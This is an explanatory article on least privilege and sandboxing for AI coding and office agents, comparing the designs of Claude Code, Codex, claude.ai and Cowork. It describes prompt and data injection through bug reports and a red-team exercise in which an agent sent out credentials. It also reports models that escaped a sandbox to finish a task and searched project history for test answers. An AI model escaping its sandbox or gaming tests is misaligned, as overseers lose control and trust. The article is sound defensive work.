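# Least privilege and sandboxing for AI agents

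## How AI agents get access, and what least privilege asks of them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with an ordinary program, which carries out the actions the model specifies, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an online service. Least privilege is the rule that any program should have only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. A sandbox, one of the main ways to apply this rule, is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. Both ideas come from computer security and are much older than today's language models. They matter for agents because the text an agent reads can change what it does, and because it may work unsupervised for long stretches, often on a machine that holds its user's private files and the keys to company systems.

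### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so an agent acts on the world through the program around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

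*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the same cycle more formally. An agent consists of a model L, a set of tools and a context ctx, which contains the instructions, the user's request and every tool call and result so far. At step t, the model computes the next action from the whole context, a = L(ctx). If that action is a tool call with result r, the harness adds a and r to ctx before step t + 1. The model therefore receives everything in the context at every step, regardless of who wrote it.

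A tool call's rights depend on the account or credentials the harness uses. When the harness runs a command, the operating system checks the permissions of the account that started the harness. When the harness calls an online service, the service checks the login or key sent with the request. In the simplest arrangement, the model has no account of its own and uses someone else's, usually the user's.

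Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness can refuse a call before it runs. But the same sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link agents to outside tools and data, must enforce their own limits.

### An agent told to fix a failing test

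Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, lists the usual steps: run the tests, read the error, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. Suppose the agent must also read the bug report in an issue tracker, where users and developers post problems, install a missing package from a public registry, and push its fix to a branch, a separate line of changes that colleagues review before merging. This job needs only modest access, much less than the developer's full account provides.

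| Step | What the step needs | What the developer's full account supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Read access to one issue | Every project the developer's login opens, with the right to post and edit |
| Edit code and run tests | Read and write access to the project folder | Every file the developer can read, and any command the developer can run |
| Install a package | Downloads from one registry | Any address on the internet, for sending as well as receiving |
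| Push the fix | Write access to one branch, briefly | Every branch and repository the developer's key opens |

The right-hand column is close to normal practice. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can do whatever the developer can do from the command line. The University of Vermont's IT guide for staff, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns that the product comes with no file restrictions configured, so a command can reach protected university data or authentication keys. Turning on the product's sandbox removes only part of the excess access. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that sandboxed commands can still read the files that hold a developer's cloud credentials and remote-login keys, unless someone adds those files to a deny list. Anthropic also documents that local MCP servers and several helper programs run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

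Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an agent could do with its access. The failing-test agent is meant to change a few lines on one branch, but its blast radius includes every cloud system that the stored keys open. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain ability and access.

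### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The rule for cutting the right-hand column down to the middle one is half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is a tutorial on computers that many people share but should not all control equally. One of the eight design principles in its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when a privilege is misused. The rule does not assume an attacker, so it applies equally to an agent that has misread a bug report.

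Two other principles on the list help put least privilege into practice. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it, so the agent's network rule should name the package registry and block everything else. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, and that any shortcut relying on an earlier check is suspect. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) restate least privilege for agents and emphasize that an agent should lose any extra right as soon as the action that required it is over. On a strict reading, the failing-test agent would hold the right to push only during the push.

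Traditional operating systems make such precision difficult. When a program asks to open a file, the system checks whether the account the program runs under may open it. All of the account's permissions apply automatically, without the program presenting any particular one. Security researchers call this ambient authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain that systems that attach a list of authorized users to each resource need a fairly stable set of names for those lists, so they assign rights to whole user accounts. The three researchers knew of none that treated each running process as a separate holder of rights. Such a system cannot distinguish the agent's commands from those of the developer whose account it uses. It applies the same check to a request for the project's test file and a request for the developer's private key, and allows both.

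*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a "nearly true" example of where this leads. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators licensed it to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the billing information was lost. The compiler was meant to use its own authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each write.

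The failing-test agent is in much the same position. It acts with the developer's authority, but some of the text that determines how it uses that authority comes from a stranger who posted the bug report. If the report refers to a file in the developer's home directory and the agent quotes that file in a public reply, the access checks in the file system and the issue tracker have both worked correctly, because each request was valid and came from the developer's account.

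Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. He called this a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket. The term "object capability" distinguishes it from what a system is able to do. The compiler would hold an object capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it. The equivalent for the agent is a handle to one issue, one folder and one branch. This would remove most of the excess in the table, but probably not all of the confusion. The compiler's code fixed which file served which purpose, but a model infers the purpose of each call from its context,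 and the stranger supplied part of that context.

### Why agents strain the rule

Least privilege assumes that somebody can say what a job requires, which is feasible for a compiler. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. Developers build an app for a fixed set of tasks and choose permissions to match, so an analyst can compare the permissions with the code. An agent has no such code to analyse, only a request in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for hosting software projects, that the work is done. The right permissions are easy to state: the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. But nobody could have stated them before the user made the request,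 and many requests leave out more than this one. For example, "Fix the failing test" doesn't mention the registry or branch the agent may need to use.

An agent's needs can also change during a task. In the GitLab case, the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. Clearing the agent's context and working out a new grant is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how to extend the grant safely while untrusted text remains in the context as an open research problem. The failing-test agent can face the same problem without a new request. An error message may show that the fault lies in a library another team maintains, which gives the agent a good reason to read a repository that nobody thought to list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed access policies written by hand quickly become inadequate for agents.

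In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, Saltzer and Schroeder already discussed the "dynamics of use", including what happens when an owner withdraws access to a file that somebody is using. Letting the person finish may expose the data, but cutting them off may ruin their work. Agents make this choice more frequent, and the user who has to make it often expected to be doing something else.

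Text from outsiders is the harder problem. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Kim and colleagues trace it to the lack of separation between data and instructions. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but a model computes its next action from the whole context and has no equivalent mark. Anyone who gets an instruction into the bug report may therefore be able to use the developer's access rights. Kim and colleagues also describe a subtler variant, data injection, in which the text contains no instruction to the agent. A bug report might give the wrong name for the missing package, and the agent would install that package because the developer asked for a working test.

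Agents need to follow some instructions found in outside text to do their work, so banning them all would be impractical, even though it would prevent many attacks. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and an agent summarizing one issue may sensibly read a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues hold that such adjustments differ from attacks in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. The nearest precedent they find is the web page that loads scripts from other sites, which browsers handle by tracking each script's origin and limiting what it can reach. Agents have trouble tracking origins because it is hard to establish where a sentence in the context came from.

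### Sources of harm and places to defend

The failing-test agent could also do damage without an outside attack. Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start. A user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly, for instance by telling it to skip a check that blocks the push. The model may misbehave by doing something harmful that nobody requested, such as deleting the test to make the error disappear. Or an outsider may attack through injected text or ordinary flaws in the harness and the software around it. The risk of misbehaviour does not fall steadily as models become more capable, because weaker models make more plain mistakes but stronger ones are better at finding ways around unwritten restrictions. Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

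Defenders can act on the model or on the environment it runs in. Training, standing instructions and classifiers that screen text make harmful actions less likely. They work well but sometimes fail. Anthropic reports that prompt injection against its then-current Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and 5 to 6% of the time when an attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but even they show that repeated attempts succeed more often, and an attacker who posts bug reports can keep posting them.

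Environment defences, namely file boundaries, virtual machines, and egress control, limit what can happen. Egress control restricts where data can be sent from inside a sandbox. Checking a command before it runs relies on the command's wording. Anthropic explains in its sandbox documentation that the operating system applies its limit to the running process, so the limit holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. This matters for test runs because they execute whatever code the project and its packages contain.

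In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which an employee, deceived by a colleague playing the attacker, started Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included a step sending cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent completed that step in 24 of 25 trials. The model's defences check for departures from the user's intent, and they had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through a file boundary around the credentials and an egress limit on the outgoing request.

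Restrictions in the environment also have limits, because they cannot distinguish good uses of a granted permission from bad ones. An agent allowed to write to one branch can still write a bad fix there, and an audited connector to the issue tracker will deliver a poisoned report just as it would an honest one. The access a task needs can therefore still be misused, and protection against that misuse has to come from the model's defences and the colleagues who review the branch.

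Saying that an agent "can" push code is ambiguous, because it could refer to a capability, a permission or authorized autonomy. A capability is something the system is able to do, such as composing a correct command to push its fix to the main branch, the version everyone uses. A permission is an access right that a system will honour when the agent uses it. For example, the repository server accepts the push because it comes with the developer's key. Authorized autonomy, which some researchers have tried to define formally, is the range of actions that whoever is responsible for the agent allows it to take without asking. In this case, the developer asked for a fix on a side branch and approved nothing beyond that. An agent running under the developer's full account has the capability and the permission to push to the main branch, but nobody authorized it to. In its cloud-hosted sessions,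 Anthropic narrows the permission to fit what was authorized by restricting pushes to the current working branch. A push to the main branch then fails, whether the user, the model or the bug report prompted it.

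## Claude Code and Codex sandboxes on the developer's own machine

Claude Code and Codex both run on the developer's own machine, next to the private files and stored keys that account for most of the failing-test agent's blast radius. Both makers confine the agent's commands on that machine rather than running them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains why: many developers have customized their laptops for their work, and some tasks depend on tools that run only on the host. Reproducing this setup in a container, a packaged software environment that runs apart from the rest of the machine, can take a lot of work. The sandbox therefore has to restrict commands that run among the developer's real files and tools. Codex had a sandbox on macOS by April 2025, when Willison (2025), a developer who writes about AI tools, looked for it. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that October.

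### From the tool call to the kernel

Suppose the project with the failing test uses JavaScript, and the model issues a tool call to run `npm test`. npm, JavaScript's usual package manager, then runs whatever test script the project defines. The harness that receives the tool call has all the rights of the developer's account, but it has the operating system start npm with fewer rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces those limits when it handles requests to open a file or a network connection.

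npm starts a test runner, which may start other programs in turn. Each new process inherits the limits of the one that started it, so a script deep inside some package has no more access than npm itself.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system. Codex runs each command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program with a profile that lists what the command may do, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the test script tries to save a file in the developer's home directory, macOS checks the path against the profile and blocks the write. Anthropic notes that because this check happens at the time of the write, a rule can protect files in folders created after the session began. Willison called `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented", which presumably makes the profiles harder for outsiders to audit, although both companies publish the code that generates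 them.

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a small program that runs a command inside its own namespaces, which are kernel features that give a process a private view of resources such as the file tree or the network. In the private file tree, the project folder is writable and the rest of the disk is read-only. This approach can protect only paths that exist, so if a protected settings file is missing, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs, then removes it. The Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, the open-source package underneath Claude Code's sandbox, can also wrap a whole session. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, and Anthropic warns that the list does not cover a repository the agent clones later.

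Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel filter that refuses chosen kinds of request from a process. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) examined Codex's earlier Linux design, which limited file access with Landlock, another kernel feature, and blocked the network with seccomp. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without this filter, a command might reach a program that has much wider rights than its own. Anthropic warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives a command access to the host.

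### How network traffic reaches a proxy

The failing-test agent also has to install a missing package, which requires network access. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can't connect to the network directly. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. Claude Code gives tools the proxy's address through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. npm reads them and sends its request for the package registry to the proxy. The proxy checks the hostname against an allowlist that starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code prompts the developer to decide whether to allow the connection.

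Many database drivers ignore these variables, so inside the sandbox they fail to connect, even to a host the developer has allowed. The kernel blocks every route out except the one the variables specify.

The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname the command supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out of the sandbox. For the failing-test agent, allowing github.com would cover strangers' repositories as well as the branch it should push to.

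Codex turns off network access by default, and a command that needs it must wait for approval. A developer can turn access on in the configuration, but OpenAI's documentation says commands then have unrestricted direct access unless the developer also enables a separate network proxy. With both settings on, Codex allows only listed destinations. On Linux, according to third-party documentation hosted by Mintlify, allowed traffic travels to the proxy through Unix domain sockets, and seccomp stops the command from opening new sockets.

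Codex also checks whether a hostname resolves to a private or local address before allowing it. OpenAI calls this check best-effort and advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to also control outbound traffic at a lower layer.

### Building a sandbox for Windows

Windows has no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, describes how OpenAI then built a sandbox in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, and InfoQ covered the design in June 2026 in *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents*.

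OpenAI rejected three existing tools. AppContainer, Windows's native sandbox, suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, but Codex runs whatever shells, build tools and package managers a task calls for. Christodorescu and colleagues found the same mismatch between agents and Android apps. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have kept the agent away from the developer's real project and tools, and home editions of Windows do not include it. Integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files, would have required OpenAI to mark the project folder as low trust. Every low-trust process on the machine could then have written to it.

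The first prototype gave the sandbox an identity of its own. Windows attaches permissions to security identifiers, which usually stand for users or groups, but a program can also create one that belongs to nobody. OpenAI created an identifier called `sandbox-write`, gave it write access to the working directory and denied it the protected folders inside. Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's rights that makes Windows run two checks before each write:

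1. The account that the command runs under must have the right to write to the file.
2. At least one identifier on the token's restricted list must have that right too. The list held `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, the Windows group that covers all users.

If `npm test` tries to change a file in the developer's documents folder, the first check passes because the developer is allowed to edit the file. The second check normally fails because nobody has given those three identifiers access. Both checks pass in the project folder, and presumably also in a folder that Everyone is allowed to write to.

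The network limit was much weaker. OpenAI wanted the prototype to work without administrator rights, which generally ruled out the Windows firewall. Codex instead set the proxy variables to a dead address and made stand-ins run in place of some common connection tools. Claude Code uses the same kind of variables, but in the prototype the kernel did not block other routes, so any program that ignored the variables could still connect. Wiesen describes the protection as "advisory" and notes that harmless programs with their own networking code would have bypassed it too.

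A firewall rule could match a user or a program, but not the extra identifier on a token. A rule for the developer's account would have cut off the developer, and a rule for Python would have cut off every use of Python. So OpenAI dropped its requirement to avoid administrator rights and had a setup program create two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account. The harness still runs under the developer's account and launches a small runner program as one of the sandbox users. The runner creates the restricted token and starts npm with it. Codex needs the runner because the harness could not reliably start a process with another user's restricted token on Windows.

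The redesign addresses ambient authority by giving the agent an account separate from the developer's. OpenAI still lists both "unelevated" and "elevated" as settings for the Windows sandbox, so a Windows user should check which one is active. Claude Code runs commands on native Windows without a sandbox because it has none for that platform. Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

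### The defaults compared

The table sets out the defaults for local work, as Anthropic and OpenAI document them.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On from the start | No, the user must turn it on | Yes, in the default permissions mode |
| Reads | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Broadly, whatever the developer's account can read |
| Writes | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | The workspace, including temporary directories such as `/tmp` |
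| Protected inside writable folders | Claude Code's own settings and extensions, shell startup files, editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration | Everything in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Network | No hosts allowed at first, and a new host needs approval | Off, and unrestricted once on unless the user also enables the proxy |
| Tools outside the sandbox | Built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks and helper programs | MCP tools, and web search, which has its own setting |
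| Native Windows | No sandbox | Codex's own sandbox |

The difference in the first row probably matters most in practice. A Claude Code user who never turns on the sandbox depends on permission prompts and rules, while a Codex user is sandboxed by default. Codex also recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, because the developer could not easily undo its edits there.

Both products protect certain folders inside the project because other programs act on their contents. For instance, Git automatically runs scripts called hooks at moments such as a commit. If the agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox with full rights. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, which also prevents sandboxed commands from making a commit, since a commit writes there. The failing-test agent would need an exception to commit its fix. Claude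 Code protects the hooks and configuration but leaves the rest of `.git` writable, so the agent can commit.

Some built-in tools run outside the sandbox, as the table's row on outside tools shows, and this affects how a Claude Code user should write rules. A sandbox setting that denies reads of a file stops shell commands from opening it, but not Claude's built-in Read tool. A permission rule that denies Read blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration. Similarly, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the built-in tool that fetches web pages. Codex can also search the web without giving commands network access, and by default it searches an index that OpenAI maintains rather than live pages. OpenAI expects this to reduce exposure to prompt injection but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

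### Why reads stay open

A test run uses files from all over the disk, including the language runtime, shared libraries and configuration. OpenAI says that limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows, so it accepts that files containing service keys may stay readable. On Windows, OpenAI had to add broader read access deliberately. Windows does not let one user read another's profile directory, so Codex's new sandbox accounts started with narrower access than the developer had, and many simple reads would have failed. Wiesen writes that the setup program now grants the accounts access to the developer's profile and to system folders.

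With file reads open, the network limit has to provide most of the protection. A test script that reads a private key cannot send it anywhere itself, but the harness sends whatever the script prints to the company that runs the model. Anthropic points out that isolation does not affect this transfer. Some of the agent's later tool calls also run outside the sandbox. If the key appears in a test log and the agent quotes the log in a reply on the issue tracker, the tracker's connector will post the key despite the file and network limits on commands.

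Claude Code lets developers block commands from reading sensitive files, either by denying individual paths or by using one setting that covers the home directory and other places that hold user files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so a developer who denies individual paths has to remember each one. Commands also inherit environment variables from the harness by default, and these can contain credentials. Blocking files doesn't affect these variables, so Claude Code has a separate setting to remove them.

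Codex offers permission profiles for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines a profile as a named policy that combines file and network rules, and presents it as a way to apply least privilege to local commands. According to *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, profiles replace the coarser sandbox modes and can deny reads of any file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep secrets. A profile for the failing-test job could allow writes to the project, block the key folders and allow network access only to the package registry, which comes close to the access the job needs. However, someone has to write the profile before the job runs, and the job may turn out to need other access.

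### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Without the sandbox, Claude Code asks before running most commands because any of them could reach the whole machine. The sandbox limits the damage a command can do, so Claude Code can run one such as `npm test` without asking. Users can also keep the prompts on while using the sandbox.

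Anthropic collected the figure from its own staff, and the announcement gives no sample size, time period or breakdown by task. The figure counts only interruptions, so it does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether a careful user would have refused any of the requests that no longer triggered a prompt. A badly configured sandbox that let everything through could reduce prompts even more.

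Fewer prompts may still improve security indirectly. Anthropic's records show that users approved about 93% of prompts, so removing one often removes little scrutiny. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frustration with approvals leads Codex users to switch to full access, where the environment enforces no rules. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review, though OpenAI cautions that the ratio depends on the task and the configuration. Like Anthropic's figure, it indicates how often the boundary interrupts work, and users are more likely to leave a sandbox on if it rarely interrupts them.

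### Files that run later and settings that load too early

A sandbox limits a process while it runs, but the files the process writes remain afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies the layout of code. A JavaScript project usually keeps its own copy of Prettier in a folder of installed packages, and the sandbox lets the agent write there because the folder is part of the workspace. Many editors run Prettier whenever the developer saves a file. If the agent had altered the copy, the next save would run the altered code outside the sandbox. Developers often set Git to ignore installed packages, so the developer might not notice the change, and colleagues reviewing the branch would not see it.

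Protected folders address this problem for files that the makers can list in advance, such as Git hooks and editor settings. No list is likely to cover everything in a project that another program will later execute, and the agent needs write access to the packages folder to install packages. OpenAI relies on the model's training for the rest. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

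A repository can include a Claude Code settings file that defines hooks, which in this product are commands the harness runs automatically. Claude Code shows a prompt asking whether the developer trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which code could run before the developer had accepted this prompt. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before asking. A sandbox around shell commands would not have helped, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the developer accepts the prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

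Anthropic has since narrowed what a repository's settings can do even after a developer trusts the repository. The settings cannot switch off the file limits. Until version 2.1.285, they could override a user's own decision to forbid commands from running outside the sandbox, but the user's decision now takes priority. Developers usually trust a folder so they can work on its code, and may never have looked at its settings.

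### When the user pastes the attacker's prompt

In the February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials on behalf of a deceived employee, without a poisoned file or a flaw in the harness. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 24 successes show how reliably Claude followed that prompt, not how often such attacks succeed in general.

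Claude Code's default sandbox settings provide only part of the file boundary and egress control that Anthropic found necessary. They leave the credentials folder readable. The outgoing request would go to a host that is not on the allowlist, so in interactive mode Claude Code would stop and ask the user, who has just pasted the prompt and believes the task is genuine. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts unless someone has locked the list. Codex's defaults have a similar result, because its sandbox leaves files readable and blocks the network but lets Codex ask for an exception.

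Stricter settings take the decision away from the deceived user. In Claude Code, a strict allowlist blocks any unlisted host without prompting the user, and a deny rule on the credentials folder prevents Claude Code from reading it. An organization can set both centrally, which is safer than relying on each employee to set them before the message arrives.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. If a required package is missing or the platform lacks support, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, whereas a sandbox that failed closed would block them. This can happen on an ordinary machine without an attack. For example, recent versions of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, come with a security policy that prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs.

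GitLab has reused Anthropic's runtime to confine its own agents' jobs, and faces the same choice when the sandbox cannot start. The job runs unprotected unless an administrator has forbidden it. Failing open is easier to defend on a laptop, where a developer may see a warning and fix the problem. An automated job may have nobody watching, and it can finish normally without any sign that the sandbox was missing.

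Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit if the sandbox is unavailable, instead of running without one. Anthropic intends the setting for organizations that require the sandbox. Claude Code will not start on native Windows machines that receive it. The sandbox runtime itself does not start if its settings file is invalid. If the default file is missing, the runtime starts with the network blocked and writes confined to a few of its own folders.

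Individual commands can also run outside the sandbox, even when it is working. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and in the ordinary mode the developer sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed. But a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. A developer who once told Claude Code to always allow `npm test` could have the test suite run with full access and see no prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired developer's approval can also let a command run outside the sandbox, because the harness is itself outside and can make exceptions. A strict mode turns these retries off.

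Some tools need exceptions because they do not work inside the sandbox. On macOS, Git cannot push over SSH from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host. The failing-test agent would hit this problem at its last step. Anthropic suggests switching the connection to HTTPS, or else excluding Git's network commands from the sandbox. Excluded commands can reach any host, so the second option removes egress control from the step that sends code off the machine.

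Codex also has rules that let chosen commands run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends them over widening access for everything. On Linux, Codex uses a bundled helper if bubblewrap is missing and shows a warning if the helper cannot create a namespace. If a container blocks the sandbox, OpenAI tells users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex inside it with full access. It warns that a malicious project could then take anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

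Administrators can limit these choices. OpenAI sets requirements for Codex that its own staff cannot override, and Claude Code accepts central settings that keep the sandbox on. Claude Code's sandbox still covers only shell commands, so Anthropic considers it insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole process, including file tools, MCP servers and hooks, inside the runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

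## Claude Cowork's virtual machine and claude.ai's hosted containers

An operating-system sandbox confines programs that run on the developer's kernel. For two other products, Anthropic isolates the agent's code further from the host machine. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in temporary containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, first ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and now runs it in the cloud by default. Many people who use these products can't read a shell command, so Anthropic could not rely on them to approve one.

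### Which kernel handles the agent's requests

A system call is a program's request to a kernel, for instance to open a file. Containers, gVisor and virtual machines differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, uses the host's kernel. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that code in the container can use some kernel functions directly, while the sandbox blocks the rest. To compromise the kernel, an attacker who controls that code needs an exploitable flaw in one of the allowed functions. A compromised kernel also exposes the host and all its other containers, because they share it.

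gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, so the code has no direct contact with the host's kernel. To get out, an attacker must first break gVisor and then find a flaw in the host kernel that gVisor's own limited access can reach.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate the virtual machine from the host. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and supplies their simulated disks and network cards.

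Brooker (2020), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the traditional view that virtual machines offer strong security with high overhead, while containers offer weaker security with little overhead. AWS wanted both strong security and low overhead when running many customers' code on the same servers. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents the result, a program that runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs. According to AWS, their only simulated devices are a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard that resets the machine. Leaving out other devices shortens start-up and gives an attacker less code to exploit.

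*Firecracker* (2020) reports that a microVM starts in around 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the time to process the request. Each microVM adds about 3 MB of memory overhead, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, another lightweight design, and 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose one. These figures exclude the memory the guest uses, which Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* counts separately. The main weakness was disk performance.

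The container and gVisor figures below are less reliable. They come from *Agent Runtime Isolation*, a secondary comparison, and give only a rough idea of scale.

| | Kernel that handles the code's requests | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Start-up | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host kernel | About 10–50 ms | About 10 MB |
| gVisor container | gVisor's own | gVisor, then the host kernel | About 100 ms | About 20 MB |
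| Firecracker microVM | A full guest kernel | The hypervisor | About 100–150 ms | About 3 MB |

A delay of a tenth of a second matters little to an agent that waits much longer for each answer from its model. Even so, companies that rent out sandboxes for agents have chosen different isolation technologies. Wondrasek (2026) reports in *Firecracker, gVisor, Containers, and WebAssembly* that E2B uses Firecracker and Modal uses gVisor. Anthropic tells developers that both provide excellent isolation, but only "with correct setup", and that the strength of an ordinary container's isolation depends on its configuration.

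### claude.ai's temporary containers

When a claude.ai user asks for a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet, Claude may write a short program to draw it. Anthropic runs that program in a gVisor container on its own infrastructure. The container's files last only for the session, and none of the code runs on the user's machine.

This keeps the damage to any one user small, but it also limits the agent, which has no lasting workspace and cannot open files on the user's computer. The main danger is to Anthropic and its other customers, because strangers' code runs on shared servers. Anthropic says its work before launch was mostly traditional security engineering, such as configuring networks and controlling how internal services identify one another. It focused its review on the parts it had written itself, because gVisor and the kernel's system-call filters had already withstood years of attack.

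Isolation layers can also be stacked. *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* (cw00h, 2025) examined the hosted version of Claude Code from the inside in October 2025. Claude Code ran in a gVisor container on a Google virtual machine, so code that escaped from gVisor and compromised the kernel beneath it would still have been inside the virtual machine.

### Cowork's design on the desktop

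Cowork needs access to the user's own files, which claude.ai's containers lack. For example, to turn an accountant's folder of receipts into a spreadsheet, it must read the receipts and write one new file. When Anthropic released a preview of Cowork for Macs on 12 January 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026), it gave Cowork a local virtual machine for such work.

The virtual machine runs on the operating system's built-in hypervisor, Apple's on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. It has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. Cowork mounts the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's own settings. Mounted folders appear inside the virtual machine, but their files stay on the host. The rest of the accountant's disk does not appear there, so the code cannot read a private key by guessing its path. This access is narrower than the default in Claude Code's sandbox, which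 leaves most of the disk readable. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis, also found a Linux virtual machine with folders shared from the host.

Cowork can mount a folder in three ways:

- Read-only access suits the receipts, which the accountant needs to keep unchanged.
- Read-write access lets the agent create, change and delete files.
- Read-write access without deletion suits a folder of finished spreadsheets, though the agent can presumably still overwrite one with wrong figures.

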